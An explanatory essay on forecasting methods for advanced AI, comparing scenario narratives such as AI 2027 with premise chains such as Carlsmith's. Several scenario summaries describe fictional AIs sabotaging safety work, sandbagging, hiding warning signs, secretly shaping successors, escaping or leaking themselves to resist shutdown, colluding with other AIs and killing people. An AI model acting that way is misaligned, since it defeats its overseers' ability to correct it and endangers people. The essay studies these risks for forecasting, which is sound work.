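# Scenario narratives and step-by-step reasoning as ways to forecast the transition to advanced AI

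## What is being forecast, and the two ways of doing it

Forecasting the transition to advanced AI means estimating when AI systems will match and then pass human ability, how the world will change while they do, and who or what will be in control afterwards. Forecasters do this in two main ways. Some write a scenario narrative, which is a story of one possible future told as a dated or ordered series of specific events. Others reason step by step, splitting the forecast into premises, stages or variables and estimating each one given the ones before it. Many forecasters do both, sometimes in the same publication.

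For example, a forecaster could use either method to predict whether AI systems will escape human control within ten years of AI automating AI research.

A story-writer picks a starting state and describes what follows from it. For example, a leading company's AI might take over all of the company's research in March of some year. By September it has trained a successor that the staff can't follow, and they do most of their checking by asking one AI about another. In the winter an engineer finds that the successor has been filing false reports about its own experiments. The writer now has to decide things that someone writing abstractly could skip, such as whom the engineer tells, whether the board believes that a rival is three months behind, and whether any government agency hears the news and has anyone who understands it. Each choice limits what can happen next, and the story ends some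 years later with people either in control or not. The result is a single path, detailed enough for a reader to identify the month where it stops being believable. It has no probability attached unless the writer adds one separately.

A step-by-step reasoner asks what would have to be true for the answer to be yes. One possible split has four premises: within the ten years, companies deploy systems capable of taking control; given that, some of those systems have aims that would lead them to try; given both, nobody notices and corrects the problem in time; and given all of that, the attempt works. Suppose the reasoner puts these at 80, 40, 50 and 50 percent (invented numbers, to show the arithmetic). The rule for combining them is

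$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

which here gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percent. A critic who would give the second premise 80 percent gets 16, and the two of them now know exactly where they differ. But the reasoner never had to think about the engineer or the board. And the 8 percent covers only the route that the four premises describe, so any other way of losing control comes on top of it.

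### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the think tank RAND, uses a definition close to this one and lists eight in all. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it. One of the eight definitions requires systems to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than matching a typical worker. Another, "transformative AI", is based on effects the size of the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of the AI's abilities.

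The forecast date depends heavily on which target is chosen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the second target requiring economic deployment as well as ability, and part to the wording of the question.

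Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. A slow takeoff is continuous and visible to outsiders, though it may still accelerate. In a fast takeoff, abilities jump faster than outsiders can follow.

A misaligned system has aims or dispositions that differ from what its developers intended. Misalignment can be trivial, as when a chatbot flatters its users. AI takeover is the extreme case of lost control, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. The sample question is ambiguous about what counts as losing control. An AI that copies itself off a company's servers has escaped control in one sense, and a forecaster who counts that will give a far higher number than one who counts only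 takeover.

Nearly every recent forecast refers to an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for the strongest model it tested in December 2025, which was above the trend line. Sarma and colleagues note that the doubling may be speeding up. Forecasters like the measure because they can extend the curve to tasks that would take a person a week or a month, the point at which AI could plausibly run research projects by itself.

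### Timing, course and outcome

A forecast can be about timing, course, or outcome, and the sample question combines all three. It starts from the date when AI automates AI research, covers the ten years after that, and ends with a result. Timing is when a capability arrives. Course is how the transition unfolds, including how fast the takeoff goes, how many companies or countries are near the front of AI development, and whether governments step in. Outcome is how the transition ends, for instance in takeover, in lasting human control, or in a handful of people holding power through AI.

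Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates that a forecast could refer to: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. After American factories adopted electricity, the productivity gains took two to four decades to show across the sector. The delay may be shorter for AI because software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 can both be right.

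Most established methods forecast when a capability will first appear. Forecasters survey people about the date, run prediction markets on it, or extrapolate trends to estimate it. The arguments about takeover and conflict concern what happens afterward, where there is less data to extrapolate from and forecasters with a good record on dates may be less accurate.

### Where the methods come from

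Scenario writing began as a way to think about nuclear war. In the 1950s and 1960s, analysts at RAND ran exercises in which participants had to respond to sketches of a crisis. They borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry, at the suggestion of the writer Leo Rosten, according to the magazine *strategy+business*. The best known of these analysts was Herman Kahn, who later founded the Hudson Institute. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined scenarios as fairly detailed accounts of imagined sequences of events that might plausibly lead to a given situation. He thought scenarios made analysts consider specifics. People who stay abstract examine no particular case because none seems more worth studying than all the others, but he thought they would learn something from working through even a few arbitrary ones. He also thought scenarios helped analysts see the branching points,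 where a critical choice sends events one way or another.

Kahn insisted that a scenario is not a predictive device. He answered the charge that scenarios drift from reality by saying that nobody yet knows what that reality will be. Some AI narratives claim more predictive value. AI 2027, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story from AI agents to superintelligence and presents it as a best guess at what might happen.

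Pierre Wack brought the method into business. In 1967 he and Ted Newland, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, took part in one of Kahn's exercises. Shell then planned using a computerised six-year forecast. An early trial at Shell's French branch combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that the result was useless for making decisions because it only restated uncertainties managers already knew about. He had more success when he first separated what earlier events had already settled from what was still open. For example, he pointed out that heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will predictably cause floods in Rishikesh within two days and in Benares some days later. Shell's planners analysed the oil-producing countries in the same way. They reasoned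 that Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink relative to its output, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher production.

Wack's article credits this work with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for when it would happen. The story became a legend in management circles, but the historical study *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) treats it with some suspicion. It argues from Shell's scenario archives that the company also used scenarios to influence other people's expectations, and that it shared early ones with British and American policymakers to warn them about the threat from the oil producers' cartel.

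The other lineage goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who often estimated quantities he couldn't look up. The standard classroom example is the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Suppose the city has 2.5 million people and one piano for every 50 of them. That makes 50,000 pianos, each of which needs tuning once a year. A tuner who tunes four pianos a day, 250 days a year, tunes 1,000 a year, so the city can support about 50 tuners. Every input is rough, but each is easier to guess than the answer, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

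The psychologist Philip Tetlock made decomposition a rule of forecasting. His research programme, the Good Judgment Project, ran large tournaments on political and economic questions and studied the people who did best, whom he called superforecasters. "Break seemingly intractable problems into tractable sub-problems" is the second of the *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* that he wrote with Dan Gardner, and its stated purpose is to expose what the forecaster doesn't know. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* presents the ten as habits that experiments have shown to improve accuracy. That evidence is for the ten habits together, and it comes from questions that mostly resolved within a year or so.

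The two techniques rest on different views of what anyone can know about the future. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to do more than call some of them plausible, whereas forecasters think they can put odds on them. They want to combine the two approaches, but several of the specialists who replied to them doubted that this works under deep uncertainty, where, in the specialists' view, there may be no odds to find.

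### The forms each method takes

The simplest form of story is a single narrative, like AI 2027. Planners in business and government more often use a scenario set, a group of contrasting futures against which they test a policy, usually without assigning probabilities. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, call the attitude behind such exercises "possibilistic" because planners consider how much an event would matter and set aside how likely it is.

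Planners normally build a set of scenarios by choosing a few uncertain features of the world and combining their values, as Wack did in France. The research group Convergence Analysis combines three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe to get nine scenarios. Adding features soon produces too many combinations to manage. One study the group describes, by Kyle Kilian and colleagues, used 14 features with 47 possible values in total, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian's team surveyed experts and used a computer to look for clusters in their answers, which reduced the set to four scenarios.

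Step-by-step reasoning also has two main forms. The first is a premise chain, which suits questions about outcome. It multiplies conditional probabilities, as shown above, to get the probability of one outcome. The second is a takeoff model, which suits questions about course. It computes how fast AI capability grows once AI speeds up AI research. Typical inputs are the share of research tasks that AI can do and the rate at which hardware gets cheaper.

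Surveys, markets and trend lines are not clearly either scenario narratives or step-by-step reasoning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting techniques into statistical ones, which extrapolate from data, and judgmental ones, which collect opinions. It treats scenario analysis as an auxiliary method outside both groups. In practice, both scenario writers and modellers take their inputs from surveys, markets and trend lines.

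### Where the line blurs

AI 2027 is a story, but it was written one period at a time, by asking at each stage what would follow from the last, and it takes many of its dates and growth rates from quantitative models. This is conditional reasoning, except that the probabilities of the steps are not multiplied together at the end. Its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was also familiar with the step-by-step tradition. He apparently wrote *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a 2019 digest of Tetlock's findings for people who forecast AI, which was published under the username kokotajlod.

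Scenarios can also be turned into premise chains. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, describe ways of drawing 30 to 50 scenarios as a network, with arrows for cause and effect. Adding a probability to every arrow would turn the network into a family of premise chains. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint effort of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, deliberately do something similar. They write scenarios by the usual process, break each one down into drivers and then into observable signals, and turn the signals into questions with definite answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the answers, and these are fed back into the scenarios. When a question resolves in a surprising way, the planners revise the scenario.

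A narrative is roughly a premise chain that keeps the details but gives no probabilities. Whether the details are worth losing the probabilities depends on four points that forecasters dispute.

One disagreement is about whether detail in a scenario helps or misleads. Defenders of AI 2027 say that when a story is specific, critics have to name the step they reject. Sceptics answer that a story can be implausible even if each step looks plausible by itself.

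Forecasters also disagree about AI character (a system's stable dispositions, such as honesty, obedience or willingness to refuse). If the first systems to automate research pass their dispositions on to their successors, the transition is strongly path-dependent, meaning that early choices have a lasting effect on which later outcomes are possible. Forecasters would then have good reason to follow those systems closely. They would gain little from doing so if later training and competition erase the early differences.

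A full account of the transition also has to include wars, races between states and political backlash, though perhaps neither method can forecast them. Tetlock's first rule for forecasters is to skip "cloud-like" questions, on which even elaborate models do no better than chance, and people disagree about how much of the AI transition falls into that category.

The last dispute is over which of the two methods has been more accurate so far, and whether the dates of enough forecasts have passed for anyone to tell.

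## The case for writing the story out

The case for scenario narratives is largely that writing one leads the writer to consider developments they would otherwise miss. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo was writing a year-by-year account of the next five years of AI. When he reached a year in which huge numbers of people were talking to chatbots, he had to decide what came next. He reasoned that people would ask the chatbots about their feelings and opinions, so the companies would train them to give bland, approved answers. Users would then find them dull and demand more personality. He told Jasmine Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction*, that he wouldn't have thought about any of this if he hadn't been going through the years in order.

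Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. He and his colleagues also think scenarios help readers. On *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast released with AI 2027, they pointed out that the heads of AI companies talk about AGI in three years and superintelligence in five. Most people think this is crazy, because the chatbot they know can do little more than a web search. A scenario fills in the steps between that chatbot and superintelligence, so a sceptic can examine them.

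### From a workshop exercise to AI 2027

Kokotajlo's 2021 account, *What 2026 Looks Like*, apparently began at an online workshop held by AI Impacts, a small think tank where he went to work after graduate school. The participants wrote timed short stories, or vignettes, about the future. Many invented a character and described a day in that person's life in 2035. Kokotajlo instead wrote a dated timeline of events, starting in the present. He estimates that he then spent half his working time for two months turning it into a blog post.

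He still makes the same distinction between fiction and scenario forecasts. Most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point, and he thinks it is dangerous to learn about the future from people who aren't trying to represent it correctly. A scenario forecast can also be entertaining, but it is the writer's best guess about the future.

The post won Kokotajlo a reputation because it anticipated several developments more than a year before ChatGPT, including export controls on AI chips and models that reason in written steps. According to *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and while he worked there he could say little in public about the future. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel he had promised, covering 2027 onwards. The sequel, AI 2027, took about five people more than half a year of full-time work.

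### How the writers work

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025. Many times, they reached an ending, scrapped the draft and started again, until they had a version they found plausible. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to cover 2025 and 2026. This is harder for 2027, when the AIs in the story start to speed up AI research and the trends bend upwards, so the scenario relies on separate quantitative forecasts from that point. For example, METR had found that AI time horizons on coding tasks were doubling every four months from 2024 onwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a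 skilled person years. They therefore chose that month for the arrival of the "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

The AI 2027 team couldn't use trends to predict how a president or a rival company would react, so they ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays an assigned role and pursues that role's goals. When the draft reached the strangest parts of 2027, the team stopped writing and played some of these games. In one, a participant suggested having the superhuman AIs build a working lie detector, which the team hadn't considered. Two countries negotiating a treaty could now question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was cheating, which made a treaty far more credible. But the president also used the machine to test the loyalty of his own side. Many people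 failed the test, and a coup and a countercoup followed. The team considered writing up one of the games as the scenario, but instead wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games. Lie detection appears in AI 2027 as one of four ways to verify a treaty.

They also sent drafts to experts. In the largest round, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people left comments, including staff from Congress and from Washington think tanks. Their comments were of limited help on politics. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team asked people how the 2028 election was shaping up, but nobody knew, so they "just picked the best guess and ran with that". In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, became law. The bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation of AI. So some of the story's technical steps are based on a model, while many of the political ones are based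 only on informed opinion, and readers can't tell which are which from the story itself.

In the last stage, after finishing an ending in which AI takes over, the writers went back to an earlier decision and wrote a second ending in which people keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues found this one harder, because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. It was also a different kind of forecast, because they fixed the outcome and asked what would most plausibly lead to it, whereas they had reached the first ending by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. The writers therefore didn't necessarily think the two endings equally likely. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

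### What AI 2027 depicts

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that leads American AI, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain calls its successive systems Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The table lists the main links in the chain until the story splits. A link is technical if it depends on what AI can do, institutional if it depends on decisions inside the company, and political if it depends on governments or the public.

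| Date in the story | What happens | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds record-size datacentres and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research | Institutional |
| Early 2026 | With Agent-1, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI | Technical |
| Mid-2026 | China's leader begins to nationalise AI research and pools computing power around DeepCent | Political |
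| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain decides not to release it | Technical and institutional |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2; the United States answers with cyberattacks, and both sides move forces around Taiwan | Political |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder and reasons in a form that people can't read | Technical |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work | Technical |
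| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 | Political and institutional |

The story depends mainly on two of its technical links. One is that the AI's reasoning becomes unreadable. Current language models write out much of their longer reasoning in words, which people can check. But each word or word fragment holds only about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. In the story, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 feed that internal state back into itself, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. The system reasons better, but its overseers can no longer follow its reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this might not happen. They write that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, misalignment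 will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

The other is how Agent-4 comes to be misaligned. OpenBrain trains its AIs to follow a document that sets out how they should behave. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part rewards honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, answers that merely look honest are rewarded as much as honest ones. Agent-4 ends up with whatever dispositions scored best. It is driven to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it treats the rules roughly as a profit-minded executive treats regulations. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a best guess and note that researchers have no consensus on what goals early AGIs would have.

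The evidence against Agent-4 is only circumstantial. It does better on some safety research when the team adds random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but such probes also give false alarms. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but DeepCent is two months behind, and other executives reply that a pause would hand the lead to China. The reader then chooses how the committee votes.

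In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own interests. Agent-5 then gains power by ordinary means: it gives excellent advice, makes money for the company, and becomes the trusted assistant of most senior officials. The scenario deliberately avoids having it hypnotise anyone, and the plot is meant to work even if Agent-5 is only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. By 2028 it is managing a robot economy and an arms build-up against China, where a second misaligned AI is doing the same. The two AIs negotiate a peace between the countries and design a joint successor loyal to both of them. In mid-2030 that successor needs the land people are living on, and it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

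In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories. Researchers then isolate saved versions of the system from different weeks and ask them all the same questions. The copies' lies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. It builds a replacement, Safer-1, that thinks in English. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Safer-1 as making AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. To protect the lead, the president forces the other American AI companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. By January 2028 the researchers have an aligned successor. The outcome isn't especially democratic. Alexander expects that if alignment succeeds, power will by default belong to a few dozen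 technology executives and government officials, which he thinks one could fairly call "technofeudalism".

The two endings of AI 2027 start from the same technology and evidence, and differ because two of the ten committee members vote differently. That makes the scenario less fatalistic than its reputation suggests. But the good ending also requires Agent-4 to accept its shutdown and the researchers to find a training method that works within about three months.

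The team was also less sure of the dates than many readers assumed. In 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The team also thought that the step from automating research engineering to surpassing people at everything, which takes most of 2027 in the story, could go up to five times slower or faster.

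### Takeovers of other shapes

AI 2027 has one leading company, one dangerous AI and one crucial vote. Other writers have imagined losing control in quite different ways.

In the influential early scenario *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that people might lose control gradually, with no crucial moment, because machine learning is best at achieving what we can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to raise people's stated satisfaction than to improve their lives. As such systems take over more of the economy and government, the measurements keep improving while people lose the ability to steer society. The second half of the essay describes a more abrupt failure, in which some systems might learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it, until a war or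 disaster sets off many failures at once. Christiano gave no dates and named no companies, real or invented. Without these details, his argument is hard to refute with a single event, but also impossible to check against the news.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer instead described one of the worst futures he found plausible. An AI that is automating research at one company develops hidden aims and copies itself out of the company. It helps to start a war between the United States and China, then releases engineered pathogens. Clymer told readers that the story was not a prediction. He was describing what could go wrong, as an engineer might for a rocket. This matters when comparing stories, because two writers who agree on the odds could still write very different ones if one describes the likeliest path and the other describes the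 path that frightens him most.

A third story, Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), works almost like an experiment on AI 2027. It keeps the dates but makes two main changes, giving OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind it and having Agent-4 resist being shut down.

Competition pushes the companies to release their systems earlier. While updating the software for a hospital network's medication dispensers, one of these systems removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four patients die. The deaths make the public and the government far more alert than in AI 2027. Agent-4, expecting its developers to catch it, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China it finds an ally in DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Back in the United States, the government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's aligned system, investigate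 each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. Agent-4 then leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, more than a dozen of which accept.

After an Iranian drone attack on a datacentre, and while Russia and China are making nuclear threats, the AIs negotiate. The two misaligned systems estimate that they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 and the White House agree. A new AI enforces the deal.

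Veld hadn't expected his ending to be so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending, which also features a deal between AIs. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both. He doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something real about the situation or his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea of a treaty-enforcing AI from AI 2027. He also thought the deal might equally well have collapsed into a world war, and chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model. Because he also made alignment slightly easier, the government more competent and the AIs more persuasive, readers can't tell how much of the happier ending comes from having more companies in the race.

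The story exposed a gap in its predecessor, AI 2027. In comments that the AI Futures Project published alongside the story, Kokotajlo conceded that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in AI 2027's slowdown ending, when realistically it would probably find some way to fight. He added that he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs might do if one were stolen and handed to the other to study.

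### What the writers say they gain

Kokotajlo gives several examples of ideas that came from writing a scenario in chronological order. While at OpenAI he wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulled ahead, and he asked what its competitors would do. Companies that had opposed regulation would now have a reason to demand it, because rules would slow the leader down. The idea appears in AI 2027, where OpenBrain's rivals call for immediate regulation in July 2027 and fail to get it. People could work this out without a story, but he argues that they usually don't, because an abstract discussion doesn't force them to ask what the second-placed company does in a particular month.

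He also thinks stories help people find where they disagree. At one workshop he helped run, participants each had three hours to write a scenario. The organisers then printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall from fastest to slowest. Two people could compare their pages and see that they agreed about the next three years, but that one then expected an explosion in AI capability and the other a gradual change in the economy. Someone with less time can start from AI 2027 and write a new branch at the first step they find implausible.

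Writing the story out works best for disagreements about how people and institutions will respond to AI. If someone thinks that power could pass quickly from humans to AIs without any AI seizing it, a sceptic can ask for a month-by-month account, and may find that it makes sense or that it needs an absurd step. But some technical disagreements would remain. One forecaster may believe that AIs could improve themselves explosively on a fixed stock of chips by finding better algorithms, while another believes that progress would stall without more hardware. Each can write a coherent story that assumes their own view. They can compare the stories to see when their futures diverge, but they will still need experiments or data on research productivity to find out who is right. Stories alone also can't settle how likely advanced AIs are to deceive the people training them.

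Writing down dates also makes forecasters accountable. Kokotajlo suspects that many experts avoid writing scenarios so that nobody can criticise their predictions later. He told Sun that plenty of employees at AI companies expect something like AI 2027 but are too busy building AI to write about it. He would most like to read scenarios by optimists. He complained that an essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a year-by-year path to a wonderful future but included little about how anyone would make the AIs safe or who would control them. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, gave no dates and assumed that alignment had already succeeded. Kokotajlo finds it ironic that AI 2027's slowdown ending may be the most detailed positive vision of AI yet written.

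Kokotajlo grants that the chance of events matching AI 2027 exactly is tiny, and he hopes different people will write many branching scenarios. So far there are few. A contest for alternatives to AI 2027 drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. In one, life carried on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its datacentre, and in another the Pope gave a speech and the world united. Most of the detailed scenarios have come from Kokotajlo's own group and its collaborators, so they share many of the group's assumptions about fast takeoff and racing, and their agreement is weak evidence that those assumptions are correct.

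Publishing a forecast can also affect what it forecasts. Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will quote AI 2027 to investors, or use the scenario's Chinese rival as an excuse to cut corners on safety. He told Sun that this keeps him up at night "a bit". But he argues that the companies would find other excuses, and that people can't avoid a danger nobody describes.

### Putting a policy into the story

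The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies. The test, described in its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, is to try writing a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. If that proves impossible, the proposal probably has a serious flaw, though one that passes may still be bad. The group compares the test to asking a construction firm for blueprints. Having them isn't enough to win the contract, but a firm that can't produce any shouldn't be considered.

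One proposal the group works through is legal liability. In the abstract, it seems sensible that AI developers would take more care if they had to pay for the harm their systems cause. If Congress passed such a law in 2026, it would apply in the autumn of 2027 in the AI 2027 scenario, when OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to make its research 50 times faster and doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned. OpenBrain may lose control of the system if it continues, but DeepCent is two months behind, so OpenBrain loses the race if it stops.

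Liability law has very little effect at this point. It may have prevented some risky public releases earlier on, but Agent-4 isn't a public release, and it hasn't yet harmed anyone who could sue. Liability makes a company pay for its mistakes after they happen. If the worst happens here, there will be no working court to award damages, so the threat of paying them can't do much to counter the fear of losing to China. DeepCent presumably isn't worried about American courts at all.

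A supporter of liability has two good replies, and the AI Futures Project accepts both. The first is that AI 2027 is the wrong test if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, because the courts will still exist after an attack and liability gives developers a reason to prevent it. The second is that nobody claimed liability would solve everything, and it could still be a useful part of a larger package. For modest policies like this, the group suggests a gentler test, which is to find a scenario in which the policy matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how far you had to depart from your usual expectations to reach it. The result always depends on the scenario. Liability fails in AI 2027 because the scenario assumes a race and a misaligned AI, so someone who doubts either assumption has no reason to accept the verdict, but does know which assumption to dispute.

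The group says the method has caught a mistake of its own. It was drafting a scenario to show how the US government should handle the transition, and it wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then the writers noticed that neither side could check whether the other was cheating, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it in an earlier year, and they say this changed which policies they would prioritise today. (The group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which depicts a verified deal of this kind, as described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.)

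These tests rely mainly on two questions. The first is what happens next. Many American strategists want to beat China to AGI, and the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would then do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China access, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up, and the goal of winning the race doesn't specify which. The second question is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests given what the others are doing. A treaty that both sides would gain by secretly breaking fails that test, but so would many real decisions, since leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. The AI Futures Project allows for this but wants the writer to give an explicit reason whenever a character ignores their own interests.

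The group also lists the method's drawbacks. Stories take longer to read than a list of principles, and writing one can make its author overconfident, an effect psychologists have studied. Stories are also bad at expressing degrees of belief. The group notes that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a narrative. AI 2027 puts its uncertainty into expandable boxes, footnotes and supplements, so anyone who reads only the story sees the theft of Agent-2 and the invention of unreadable reasoning described in the same confident present tense.

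## The case for arguing premise by premise

A premise chain gives a probability for every step, so critics can dispute each one separately. AI 2027, by contrast, doesn't give the odds that China steals Agent-2. The best-known premise chain for AI takeover is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to be true for misaligned AI to disempower humanity by 2070. He picked that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

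### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And they understand reasonably well what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

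The table gives his original probabilities, from April 2021. Each one assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: by 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
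| Harmful power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. The two premises he put at 40 percent lower it the most, and his reasoning about them is the most interesting part of the report.

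He expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would be safe in every possible situation, because developers select systems for their behavior without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But the alignment premise covers only the situations a system will actually encounter. For those, it might be enough to limit what the system can do, monitor it, or train hard against any visible attempt to gain power. He also wondered how often a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy. A system could pretend to be safe, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody detected the deception, and people would be watching for it.

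His doubts about disempowerment concerned scale. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of everyone losing control of everything. He thought the world might respond effectively at that point, though things would already look dire.

He explained the other numbers more briefly. The 65 percent for feasibility came from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research, and he invited readers to replace it with their own. He gave incentives only 80 percent because collections of narrow, specialised systems might perform most tasks. On harmful power-seeking, he expected warning signs and strong commercial reasons to avoid such mistakes, but he was pessimistic about international coordination and thought that less responsible developers would go ahead anyway.

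Carlsmith didn't trust the total very much. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted this was a weak check because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six.

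### What the premises bring into the open

Writers on AI risk had made arguments with this many steps for years, mostly without listing the steps. Carlsmith pointed out that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* can also be read as a chain: superintelligence arrives eventually, takeoff may be fast, a fast takeoff probably gives one system a decisive advantage, alignment is tricky, and misaligned systems seek power. Bostrom put no probabilities on these steps, so readers have to guess how likely he thought the outcome was.

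Listing the premises also shows which parts of a familiar story the argument doesn't need. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a fast takeoff or a single AI that dominates the world. Several systems, each with limited power, could together disempower people. AI 2027 has both a fast takeoff and a clear leader, so a reader who finds those implausible might dismiss the danger along with the story. The same reader would still have to address all six of Carlsmith's premises.

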